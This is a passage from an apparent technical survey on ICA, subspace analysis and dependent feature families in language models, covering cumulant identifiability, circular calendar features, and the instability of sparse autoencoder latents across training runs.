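To build an example, take three independent exponential variables and subtract 1 from each, which gives them zero mean, unit variance and a third cumulant of 2. Add to each a fair coin toss of 1 or −1, where the first two tosses are independent and the third makes the product of all three equal to −1. Then divide the sums by √2. The resulting sources are pairwise independent. Their third cumulants are all about 0.71, so none is zero, and κ₁₂₃ is about −0.35. The third-order tensor corresponds, up to a constant factor, to the polynomial

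x³ + y³ + z³ − 3xyz = (x + y + z)(x² + y² + z² − xy − yz − zx).

This polynomial depends only on the sum x + y + z and the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes around the direction (1, 1, 1) therefore leaves it unchanged, so the third cumulants allow infinitely many sets of axes. The fourth-order tensor of these particular sources is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, so an analyst who knew it was diagonal could identify the sources from it.

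The fourth-order criterion can fail as well. For distinct numbers a, b and c, consider the tensor that corresponds to the polynomial

a(x² + 2yz)² + b(y² + 2xz)² + c(z² + 2xy)².

Its fourth cumulants are a, b and c, and all the cross-cumulants that must be zero under pairwise mean independence are zero. The same cross-cumulants are also zero along the mutually perpendicular directions (1, −2, −2)/3, (−2, 1, −2)/3 and (−2, −2, 1)/3.

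The third-order criterion is also not necessary when there are more than two sources. For two fair coins and their product, each source's third cumulant is zero, but the only nonzero third-order cumulant, κ₁₂₃, determines the axes.

These examples rely on exact relations between cumulants that general sources do not have, so they do not contradict the main theorem. But they mean that checking the fourth cumulants one by one gives a full guarantee only for two sources. With three or more, an analyst who can assume mean independence can use Mesters and Zwiernik's conditions instead. Mean independence sets the cumulants responsible for these failures to zero.

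### An algorithm for a few sources

Ribot and colleagues base an algorithm on the fourth-order pattern. The algorithm whitens the data, estimates all fourth-order cumulants and uses gradient descent over the orthogonal matrices to minimize the sum of the squared entries κᵢⱼⱼⱼ in the new coordinates. A version for ordinary ICA minimizes all off-diagonal entries instead.

The first test of the new algorithm used a family of two-source distributions that ranged from independent to strongly dependent. At the dependent end, the pair lay inside a diamond, so a large value of one source limited the range of the other. Every distribution in the family was pairwise mean independent and had distinct fourth cumulants. With one million samples, the new algorithm found the true sources across the whole family. FastICA, JADE and the ICA version of the algorithm found them only when the weight on the dependent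 part was below about 0.6. Above that weight, they found other directions that came closer to independence.

Under pairwise mean independence, the true sources are always a stationary point of the fourth-order ICA objective, so a small rotation does not change the objective to first order. This agrees with Kawanabe and Müller's analysis of variance-dependent sources. But when the off-diagonal cumulants are large, a different rotation can achieve a better objective value than the true sources, and a better optimizer would then be more likely to return the wrong sources.

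With 25 random starting points and one million samples, the new algorithm recovered up to four sources but failed with five or more. The number of starting points it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² for n sources, so five sources would take about 1,000 starts, and ten would take about 100 million if the trend continued. When the search succeeded, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts, so the main obstacle in these tests was the search rather than a lack of data.

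The researchers also analysed an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. It had 91,648 measurements from 64 electrodes, which they reduced to five principal components that explained 93% of the variance. They measured the fit by the size of the entries that should be zero, relative to that of the whole fourth-order tensor. The best result for the independence pattern was 0.54, from JADE, so even the most independent components found were far from having a diagonal tensor. For pairwise mean independence, the new algorithm reached 0.09, compared with 0.34 for JADE and 0.41 for FastICA.

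Part of this improvement is automatic, since the new pattern requires fewer zeros and the algorithm minimizes exactly the entries that should be zero. The ICA version of the algorithm also reached 0.10 from one of its 50 starting points, although the solution that ranked best on the algorithm's own measure scored 0.18. One of the new components matched the subject's eye blinks, which ordinary ICA can usually find too. The true sources in the recording are unknown, so the better fit supports the weaker assumption but doesn't show that the components are more accurate.

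### More sources than dimensions

All the theorems above on single sources assume that A is square and invertible. When the mixture is overcomplete, no linear transformation recovers the sources, and Ribot and colleagues leave this case open.

Eriksson and Koivunen showed in the 2000s that if the sources are fully independent, none is Gaussian, and no two columns of A are proportional, the data still determine the columns up to order and scaling. The source values at any given moment remain uncertain, because several combinations can produce the same data point.

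Zeros in the fourth-order tensor are much less informative in this setting. Suppose three sources generate two-dimensional data, which have five distinct fourth-order cumulants. If the sources are independent, all five depend on only three source cumulants, which restricts the possible directions. If the sources are only mean independent, three cross-cumulants are also free. These six numbers can reproduce the five observed cumulants for any three directions, provided no two are parallel, so the pattern of zeros at this order rules out none of them. An analyst would need other orders or further assumptions, such as sparsity, to identify the directions.

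With independent blocks, the cumulant tensor of the data is a sum of one term for each block, and each term lies entirely within that block's subspace. Such a sum is called a block term decomposition. De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, proved for several types of three-way arrays that this decomposition is unique under certain rank conditions, except for the order of the terms and a change of coordinates inside each one, as in ISA. Applying such a theorem to a mixture requires showing that the cumulants of the blocks meet its conditions.

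Cumulants of a fixed order can determine only a limited number of blocks. Four-dimensional data have 35 distinct fourth-order cumulants. Each two-dimensional block has nine unknowns, five for its own fourth-order cumulants and four to specify its plane. Three blocks therefore have 27 unknowns, but four have 36, which is too many for 35 cumulants to determine. Having fewer unknowns than cumulants does not prove that a unique solution exists.

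Overlapping subspaces cause another problem. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line. If both blocks contain variation along that line, the fourth-order cumulants do not show how much of it belongs to each. An analyst might then recover both planes but be unable to divide the data between them. In the square model, oblique projections make this division possible.

Results on block-sparse signals address a different problem, that of finding which blocks of a known dictionary are active. In *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, Eldar and Mishali (2009) show that the answer is unique if at most k blocks are active at a time and the directions in any 2k blocks are linearly independent. If two different sets of coefficients gave the same data point, their difference would combine directions from at most 2k blocks to give zero, which linear independence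 forbids. In four dimensions with k = 1, the condition allows any number of planes, any two of which meet only at the origin.

This uniqueness holds even if the blocks are statistically dependent, but it assumes that the analyst already has the right blocks. Block-sparse featurizers, which learn groups of directions from a network's activations, must also estimate the blocks. No theorem as general as Theis's appears to cover independent blocks in overcomplete mixtures.

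### Nonlinear mixtures

When the data are a nonlinear function of the sources, independence alone is not enough to recover even single sources. Many nonlinear transformations of the same data produce independent components, so theorems on recovering the sources need further assumptions about the mixing function or how the sources' distributions change.

Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, extend earlier results that required all sources to be independent and to satisfy a sparsity condition, which limits which sources influence which observed variables. They allow some sources to violate one or both requirements if their distributions vary enough across known conditions. They also prove results for sources that form irreducible independent groups of different sizes.

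The block ambiguity is larger in the nonlinear case than in the linear case. An analyst can recover a block only up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear function of its coordinates. Such a function can change the lengths of different points by different amounts, so even the norm of a block loses its meaning. The theorems also require the mixing function to be invertible on the data it produces, so they cover mixtures with at least as many observed variables as sources, but not overcomplete ones.

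## Dependent families of features in trained networks, 2024 to 2026

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined a version of the irreducible block for language model features. Their definition distinguishes features that need several dimensions from bundles of simpler features. It resembles Theis's definition, but the two give different results for several kinds of family that networks are likely to contain.

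### Two ways to split a feature

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some inputs and is inactive on all others. They take the distribution of this vector over the inputs where the feature is active, then rotate and shift the coordinates to divide the vector into parts a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of coordinates meets either of two conditions:

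- **Separable:** a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names are an approximate example.
- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where the two terms do not overlap and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis and switches on one at a time (a one-hot code).

ISA has only the first condition. It applies this condition to all the data, including inputs where the feature is inactive, and allows any invertible linear map. As a result, neither kind of irreducibility implies the other.

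Engels and colleagues treat latitude and longitude as two features, but in ISA they form one irreducible block, because both are zero away from place names and are therefore dependent. Three equally likely dog breeds form an equilateral triangle, which is also an irreducible block in ISA. Under Engels and colleagues' newer definition, the triangle is a mixture, because a line through two of its corners holds two thirds of the points. The parallelogram from the start of ICA is reducible in ISA, because an invertible map turns it back into a square with independent coordinates. No rotation does this, so it is irreducible under the newer definition. Whitening the data first would remove the disagreement about the parallelogram.

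Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional irreducible features that are independent of one another and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This model is close to Cardoso's sum of independent vectors, but it has more feature directions than the activation space has dimensions.

Real activations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a band around a line, where the band's half-width is 0.1 times the points' root mean square distance from the line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

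For a uniform circle, the best band lies along the edge and holds about 22% of the points. For seven equally likely points evenly spaced on a circle, it holds 2/7, or about 29%. A literal reading of the formula for a mixture would class those seven points as reducible, because a line through any two of them misses the other five. The index is therefore a better guide than the strict definition for features such as the days of the week.

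### Circles of days, months and years

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues started from the directions in SAE dictionaries:

1. Group dictionary directions that have a high cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct each activation from one group alone, ignoring activations where no latent in the group is active.
3. Project the reconstructions onto pairs of principal components, and inspect them by eye or with the two indices.

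They applied this to about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, grouped into 1,000 clusters, and inspected roughly half of them by hand. Three clusters contained circles, on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appeared in order. They also ranked all 1,000 clusters by separability times one minus the mixture index, and the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the two indices put the months 105th, so the months' rank is less secure than the other two.

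In Mistral 7B, a larger language model, they inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters from layer 8 and again found days and months. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. Such features might be rare, most might have more than two dimensions, or the clustering might miss them. The search groups latents by direction without measuring whether they are active together, so it can find only families whose members point in similar directions.

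The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component represents intensity, which determines the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole structure is better described as a cone.

### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether networks use the circles seen in plots for computation. Their prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", covered every combination of seven days with seven durations and of twelve months with twelve durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so it apparently cannot use its circles for this task.

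For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle within the five leading principal components of the activations at the day or month. They then moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

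At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle fitted directly to that layer put the answer for the new day 2.58 logits ahead of the original answer. Logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities, and this lead made the new answer about 13 times as probable. The plane from the SAE clusters gave a lead of 2.01, or about 7.5 times. When the researchers reused both at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the circle left the two answers about equally probable. The SAE plane therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one layer.

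They also moved the point to positions off the circle and found that Mistral's answer followed the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. These results are good evidence that the model uses the two coordinates together, but they cover only two small sets of calendar terms and do not establish that activations generally consist of independent blocks.

### Where the circles come from

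The statistics of the training text may explain the shape. If the similarity between two months' contexts depends only on how many months apart they are, counted around the year, the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are sine and cosine waves around the calendar. If similarity also falls smoothly with distance, the slowest sine and cosine account for most of the variation between months, and using them as coordinates puts the months on a circle.

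*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) bases its theory on such low-order correlations. Its proofs are about word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, but the predicted shapes also appear in larger language models: circles for cyclic time, open curves for historical time and curved sheets for maps.

The same family of features can take different forms in models of different capacity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) compares models of several latent sizes. At one size, the months and the Roman numerals both lie in order. At another, the numerals keep their order but the months are orthogonal to one another. Twelve orthogonal months form a one-hot code, which Engels and colleagues would class as a mixture. Whether "month" is an irreducible feature in their sense therefore depends partly on the model.

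### Dependence between ICA components of embeddings

The circles came from inspecting SAE clusters. A more direct test of the old models is to run ICA on a network's vectors and measure the dependence that remains. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, did this for 300-dimensional word embeddings. For each pair of components they computed

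E[Sᵢ²Sⱼ²],

which is 1 if the two are independent and otherwise equals 1 plus the covariance of their energies.

A component for DNA and proteins scored 2.32 when paired with one for acids. If a common volume control scaled both, their shared variance factor would have a variance of 1.32. The components for Greek places and goddesses scored 2.00, and those for cooked dishes and beer scored 1.93, but the dishes component scored 0.99 when paired with one for statesmen and astronomers. The two components in each pair are uncorrelated.

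Words that belong to both topics produce the high scores. "Ribose", a sugar in RNA, contributes a product of 3,756 to the average for DNA and acids, more than 1,600 times that average. The association makes sense, but the scores depend so heavily on a few words that they could change noticeably with the vocabulary.

Oyama and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a language model, which of two word lists was closer in meaning to a component's top words. It chose the list from the most strongly correlated component in 69% of comparisons and the list from a weakly correlated one in 27%, and was undecided in the rest. When the fifth most correlated component replaced the most correlated one, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. Components with more strongly correlated energies therefore tend to be closer in meaning, at least as GPT-4o mini judges it, and the similarity declines gradually as the correlation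 weakens.

The researchers then linked 150 components in a tree that keeps the strongest correlations. The tree joins DNA to acids, organs and evolution, and Greek places to goddesses, Roman names and archaeology. A ring has too few neighbours per component to reproduce these links. *Axis Tour* (2024) puts ICA components of embeddings into one order, using a travelling-salesman search that maximizes the cosine similarity between vectors representing adjacent axes. Part of the resulting order runs from the Balkans through Russia, central Europe and France to Canada and Australia. The method arranges components that have already been estimated by similarity, and does not test whether their energies are correlated.

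### ICA on language-model activations

The closest counterpart for activations is *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which fitted FastICA to a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Annotators labelled 127 of 150 randomly chosen components with high confidence, and a second annotator fully supported 121 of those labels. The components were more strongly non-Gaussian than SAE directions. Such components can still depend on one another, but the main results include no measure of this dependence.

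One example hints at it. In a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, components labelled "Department" and "Investment" were both among the five strongest in GPT-2's layer 10 for three of the uses, and neither was for the fourth. Four occurrences of one word are far too few to estimate a correlation. But Liu and Han have released their fitted components, so other researchers could compute the embedding study's statistic for those components.

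Such a measurement would have to account for their preprocessing. They scaled every activation to length one before fitting because large outliers made FastICA unstable. Differences in length act like differences in contrast between photographs, so removing them should also remove some of the energy correlation in the raw activations.

### Rare circles and rare exclusions

How large an energy correlation should one expect from a family? Take a uniform circle of radius 1 that is active with probability p and zero otherwise. Its coordinates have average energy p/2, average fourth power 3p/8 and average product of energies p/8. Their energy correlation is therefore

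(p/8 − p²/4) / (3p/8 − p²/4) = (1 − 2p)/(3 − 2p).

If the circle is active 1% of the time, the correlation between its squared coordinates is about 0.33, because a nonzero value in either coordinate means the whole feature is active. If the circle is always active, the correlation is −1, because the squares must add up to 1. If it is active half the time, the correlation is exactly zero, even though the coordinates are still strongly dependent. The same two coordinates can therefore look like sources that share a common scale, sources that trade off against each other or unrelated sources, depending only on how often the circle is active.

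Mutually exclusive features are harder to detect. Two on-off features that are each active with probability p, but never together, have a correlation of −p/(1 − p). For features active 0.1% of the time, that is about −0.001. Squaring the values doesn't change the correlation, since they are all 0 or 1. Unrelated features this rare are almost never active together either, so exclusion hardly changes the data.

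The table compares this pair with two kinds of co-active pair. In the first, each feature is active 0.1% of the time, and the two are active together for half of that time. In the second, a broad feature is active 1% of the time and a narrow one 0.1%, and the narrow one is active only when the broad one is. The second column of numbers uses features scaled to zero mean and unit variance, so its value is 1 for independent features. The third column is mutual information divided by the geometric mean of the two entropies.

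| Pair | Energy correlation | Average product of energies | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active together half the time | 0.50 | 499 | 0.37 |
| Narrow feature within a broad one | 0.31 | 99 | 0.22 |
| Mutually exclusive | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00013 |

Under exclusion, the average product is 0.002 instead of 1, but estimating it requires counting joint activations, and two independent features would be active together only about once per million tokens. In three million tokens, they would still have a 5% chance of never being active together. An SAE with 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, so if all its latents were independent and this rare, nearly 16 million pairs would appear exclusive.

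The choice of measure therefore affects which families a search returns. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes clusters built from the normalized mutual information in the table, with each latent treated as on or off for a whole sample. The procedure keeps the 1% of pairs with the highest values, divides the resulting network into communities and drops those with fewer than four latents, which leaves 814 clusters. This ranking strongly favors families of latents that are active together. It will mostly miss families of rare, mutually exclusive latents unless other latents that are co-active with them link them.

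*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses a measure that treats the two kinds more evenly. It sets sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and −1 otherwise, and fits an Ising model, a standard model of interacting on-off variables:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ ).

The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, given the others, and negative if they exclude each other. For two latents alone,

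J = ¼ log( p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁) ),

where p₁₁ is the probability that both are active, p₁₀ that only the first is, and so on. The pair that is co-active half the time has J ≈ 1.9. For the exclusive pair, J goes to minus infinity, however rare the features are. Even if they were active together at 1% of the rate expected by chance, J would be about −1.15, so exclusion no longer disappears next to co-activity. The coupling still has to come from counts of rare events, so the need for a great deal of data remains.

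### Seven weekdays and the choice of axes

Even when a search finds the right plane, low-order statistics may not determine axes within it. For example, the seven days of the week could be equally likely and evenly spaced on a circle. Any moment of order r, such as the average of x³y for r = 4, is the average of a weighted sum of sines and cosines of kθ, where k is at most r. These terms average to zero over the seven days unless k is a multiple of 7, and over a uniform circle unless k is zero. All moments below order seven therefore match those of the uniform circle, which has no preferred axes.

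The moments of the seven days first differ from those of a uniform circle at order seven, where the average of cos⁷θ is zero for the circle but can reach 1/64 for the days. Third- and fourth-order methods cannot detect this difference, so every pair of axes in the plane is equally good for them, just as in a spherical block. The moments of twelve evenly spaced months would match those of the circle up to order eleven.

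Other measures of non-Gaussianity do little better. FastICA often uses the log of the hyperbolic cosine, which treats positive and negative values alike. Waves with odd k therefore contribute nothing, and the first wave that distinguishes the seven days from the circle has k = 14.

Weekdays are not equally frequent in text, and their positions in Mistral are not perfectly regular. These deviations may lead an algorithm to choose one pair of axes, but that choice would reflect how often people write about each day and would not make either axis a meaningful feature by itself.

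### Families for blocks and families for maps

A circle of weekdays is close to what ISA was designed for. The norm of the block gives the strength of the feature and the angle gives the day, just as they give the response strength and the phase of the stripes for a complex cell. Keeping the two coordinates in one block also raises the likelihood that Hyvärinen and Hoyer used, because on a circle of radius 1 the sum of block norms is always 1 when the coordinates share a block but averages 4/π (about 1.27) when they are separate sources.

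The cone requires a third coordinate for intensity. The block is no longer spherical, because intensity has its own axis while the plane does not. It is also not pairwise mean independent, because a large value on the circle implies a high intensity.

A topographic map suits families whose dependence fades gradually, such as the topics found in word embeddings. DNA, for example, is related to acids, organs and evolution to different degrees, with no clear boundary where the group ends. A component that needs three or more neighbours can have them on a two-dimensional grid, but a tree with strong hubs may not fit.

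Mutually exclusive features violate the assumptions of both ISA and topographic ICA. A one-hot family can in principle be an ISA block, because no linear map can split it into independent parts. Such a split would put four of its points at the corners of a parallelogram, and no four points of a one-hot code form one. But the usual likelihood does not favor grouping the features. If one output is 3 and its exclusive partner is 0, the sum of norms is 3 whether or not they share a block. On a topographic map, the penalty is likewise the same wherever the partner is placed. A shared variance also predicts positively correlated energies, whereas the energies of mutually exclusive features are negatively correlated.

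Hierarchies cause a different problem. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives the word "Bayesian" as an example, for which one of the active broad features responds to words such as "mathematical", with a narrower feature for "maths" and "Calculus" beneath it. Let p and c be on-off values for a broad feature with direction a and a narrow one with direction b. Then

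pa + cb = (p − c)a + c(a + b).

On the right, p − c is active only when the broad feature appears without the narrow one, so p − c and c are mutually exclusive. The two descriptions give exactly the same activations, and the block ambiguity of ISA allows either, so ISA can find the plane that holds the two features but cannot distinguish a hierarchy from an exclusion. Ordinary ICA has more trouble because the features are correlated even before squaring (0.31 in the table), and whitening would remove that correlation and change the directions. Deeper hierarchies also lead to large blocks, since every narrow feature depends on the one above it.

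Dependence between blocks is the most general difficulty. Dates often contain both a weekday and a month, so the two circles are probably active together more often than chance would predict. Strict ISA would then merge them into one larger block. Enough such links, even weak ones, would merge every feature into a single block, as contrast does for photographs. Engels and colleagues assume that their irreducible features are independent of each other, but their indices test only what happens inside each cluster. An analyst who wants separate circles for days and months has to tolerate some dependence between blocks and decide how much.

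Features can also depend on one another from one activation to the next. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the prior implicit in a standard SAE does not depend on which image patches are neighbours, although a single object often covers several neighbouring patches. The likelihoods of ISA and topographic ICA also omit dependence between inputs, which Keller and Welling's autoencoder partly models for image sequences.

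## How dictionaries of single directions handle feature families, 2025 to 2026

An ordinary SAE gives each latent one fixed direction and doesn't group latents into blocks. If a network represents the weekdays as a circle, the SAE has to reconstruct that circle from several latents. Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how SAEs do this and whether two training runs do it the same way.

### Covering a circle with single directions

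The coefficients of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are normally zero or positive, so two latents can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions. Reconstructing a circle centred on zero takes at least three latents. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once.

Adding latents can lower the sparsity penalty even when the reconstruction is already exact. Many SAEs minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the coefficients. Suppose that N latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and that each point on the circle is a combination of its two nearest latents. The sum of the coefficients then averages (N/π)tan(π/N), which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. This average approaches 1, the constant norm of a two-dimensional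 block, only when there are many latents and each covers a short arc.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found this pattern, which they call tiling. Their term "feature manifold" means a feature whose values form a curve or surface. The loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

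### When one manifold takes most of the latents

Those dozens of latents could have represented rarer features instead. To study this trade-off, Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves a single feature and that the features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often feature i is active and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when nᵢ latents serve it. They let the frequencies fall as i^−(1+α) and the loss on each feature fall as n^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent lowers the loss equally wherever it goes, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

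If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N, the number of latents in the SAE. If β is smaller, common manifolds take up a growing share of the latents, and the number of features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents has latents for about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, only the most frequent feature was a manifold, and an SAE with 100 million latents had latents for just 3 million features.

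Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, by how often each is active. The frequencies fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the slope is −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26, which is in the harmless regime. Neither estimate is reliable, because tiling would change how often latents are active.

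The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and adding latents still helped at 10,000. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension, one in each direction along each axis. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of their weekday and month circles varies with intensity, so the second case seems closer to real networks. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against a scaling problem.

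They also looked for latents with nearly identical directions, which a fine tiling would produce. They found few in Gemma Scope. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, whenever a latent's nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, that neighbour was inactive. An SAE for the image classifier Inception-v1 had many close pairs, but these could be duplicates. The check can detect only very fine tilings, since 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.966 with their neighbours, which is below the 0.97 threshold.

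### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a set error. In shattering, different regions of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap heavily across regions, but no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

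A theorem in the paper shows that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold if k latents span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, and the reconstruction error is small. For a plane, the cosine limit is 1/3. A circle centred on zero cannot meet this limit in an SAE with non-negative coefficients, because any set of latents in the plane that reaches the whole circle includes a pair with a cosine of −1/2 or lower. With four latents along the axes, for example, opposite latents have a cosine of −1. The theorem is therefore more useful for manifolds that lie to one side of zero, such as a cone.

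The researchers tested the three outcomes on 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, which they embedded in 128 dimensions and added together. SAEs with 512 latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active per input. The manifolds shattered when fewer latents were active and became diluted when more were.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, such as colours or temperatures, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace, which the researchers classify as dilution.

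The latents for years are an example of a diluted code. Some were active for years with the same last digit, and others indicated the decade. Ten latents of each type could identify every year in a century. Each of these latents makes sense on its own, so a large group does not always mean that an SAE has broken a feature into meaningless pieces.

The three outcomes also affect how to search for families. Latents that capture a subspace can be perpendicular, and latents that shatter it are rarely active together. The researchers compared five similarity measures on only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most clearly, while the cosine similarity of directions and the correlation of activations failed. When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method also found a group that nobody had specified beforehand,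 made up of latents for degrees of measurement error in scientific text.

### Ninety-six runs of one SAE

If several sets of directions describe a manifold equally well, different training runs may find different sets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* offers this as an explanation for SAEs that change with the random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues examined it directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

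The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using one billion tokens of text for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept only the 64 largest coefficients. All runs received the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their initial values. For each latent in one run, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Requiring one-to-one matches gave nearly the same result.

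In the comparison of SAE types, about 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In the comparison of models, the figures were 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size. Stable latents often responded to phrases or grammatical constructions, such as "so as to", while unstable ones tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones.

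Stable latents also carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The researchers removed randomly chosen stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable latents reduced the explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on next-token prediction. Removing the stable latents worsened both considerably more.

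The proportions depended strongly on how the SAE enforced sparsity. In the table, a ReLU SAE has a penalty on the sum of its coefficients, a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, and a HierarchicalTopK SAE must work with several limits on the number of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
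| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

JumpReLU explained as much variance as the largest TopK setting with a third as many unstable latents, so the instability depends partly on the training objective. When two bases need the same number of active latents, a limit on that number does not distinguish between them. A penalty on the coefficients can still be lower for one basis and lead every run to learn it.

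The unstable share also depended on the model and layer. With 16,384 latents, it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% at layer 10, and in Gemma 2 2B it was between 0.5% and 4.2%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8% when the dictionary grew to 65,536 latents.

### Reproducible subspaces and block ambiguity

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from one run to the next, but together they covered much the same directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found the leading directions of all the unstable latents in one run. These directions accounted for the unstable latents of another run almost as well as for those of their own.

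This resembles block ambiguity, where the data determine a subspace but not the axes inside it, but the subspace here is far larger than the one containing a circle of weekdays. The researchers measured its size by effective rank, roughly the number of equally important directions in a set. For equal numbers of latents, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for the unstable ones and 620 for the stable ones, out of 768 dimensions. A subspace this large could contain many separate families.

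The matching rule also makes small blocks look stable. Its cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees. If every run covers a plane with four latents along the positive and negative axes, the axes of another run are never more than 45 degrees away. Every latent therefore has a match, and rotation within the plane cannot by itself make a latent count as unstable in the study. With randomly rotated axes and two latents per axis, the chance of a match is about 90% in three dimensions, 17% in ten and 5% in fourteen.

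The researchers' synthetic example has the same difficulty. They placed 80 features in general directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in one shared plane, then summed eight features to create each data point. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. If the SAEs had scattered 20 latents around the plane, nearly all would have had matches across runs, so the low figure suggests that they used very few latents there or mixed in directions from outside the plane. The subspace was more similar across runs than chance would predict, but the instability was probably not just a change of axes.

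Gerasimov and colleagues present the example as one mechanism that can produce unstable latents and do not claim that it explains all of them. They compare directions, not joint activity, so their analysis does not show that the unstable latents form a dependent block in the sense of ISA.

### Rare features, short training and common variance

Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but 0.18% of a billion tokens is still 1.8 million examples. Rarity does not explain their small effect on reconstruction either, because the test removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and the unstable group was active more often in total. However, the test did not match the two groups on activation strength, and stable latents more often had large activations.

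Longer training removes only some of the instability. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

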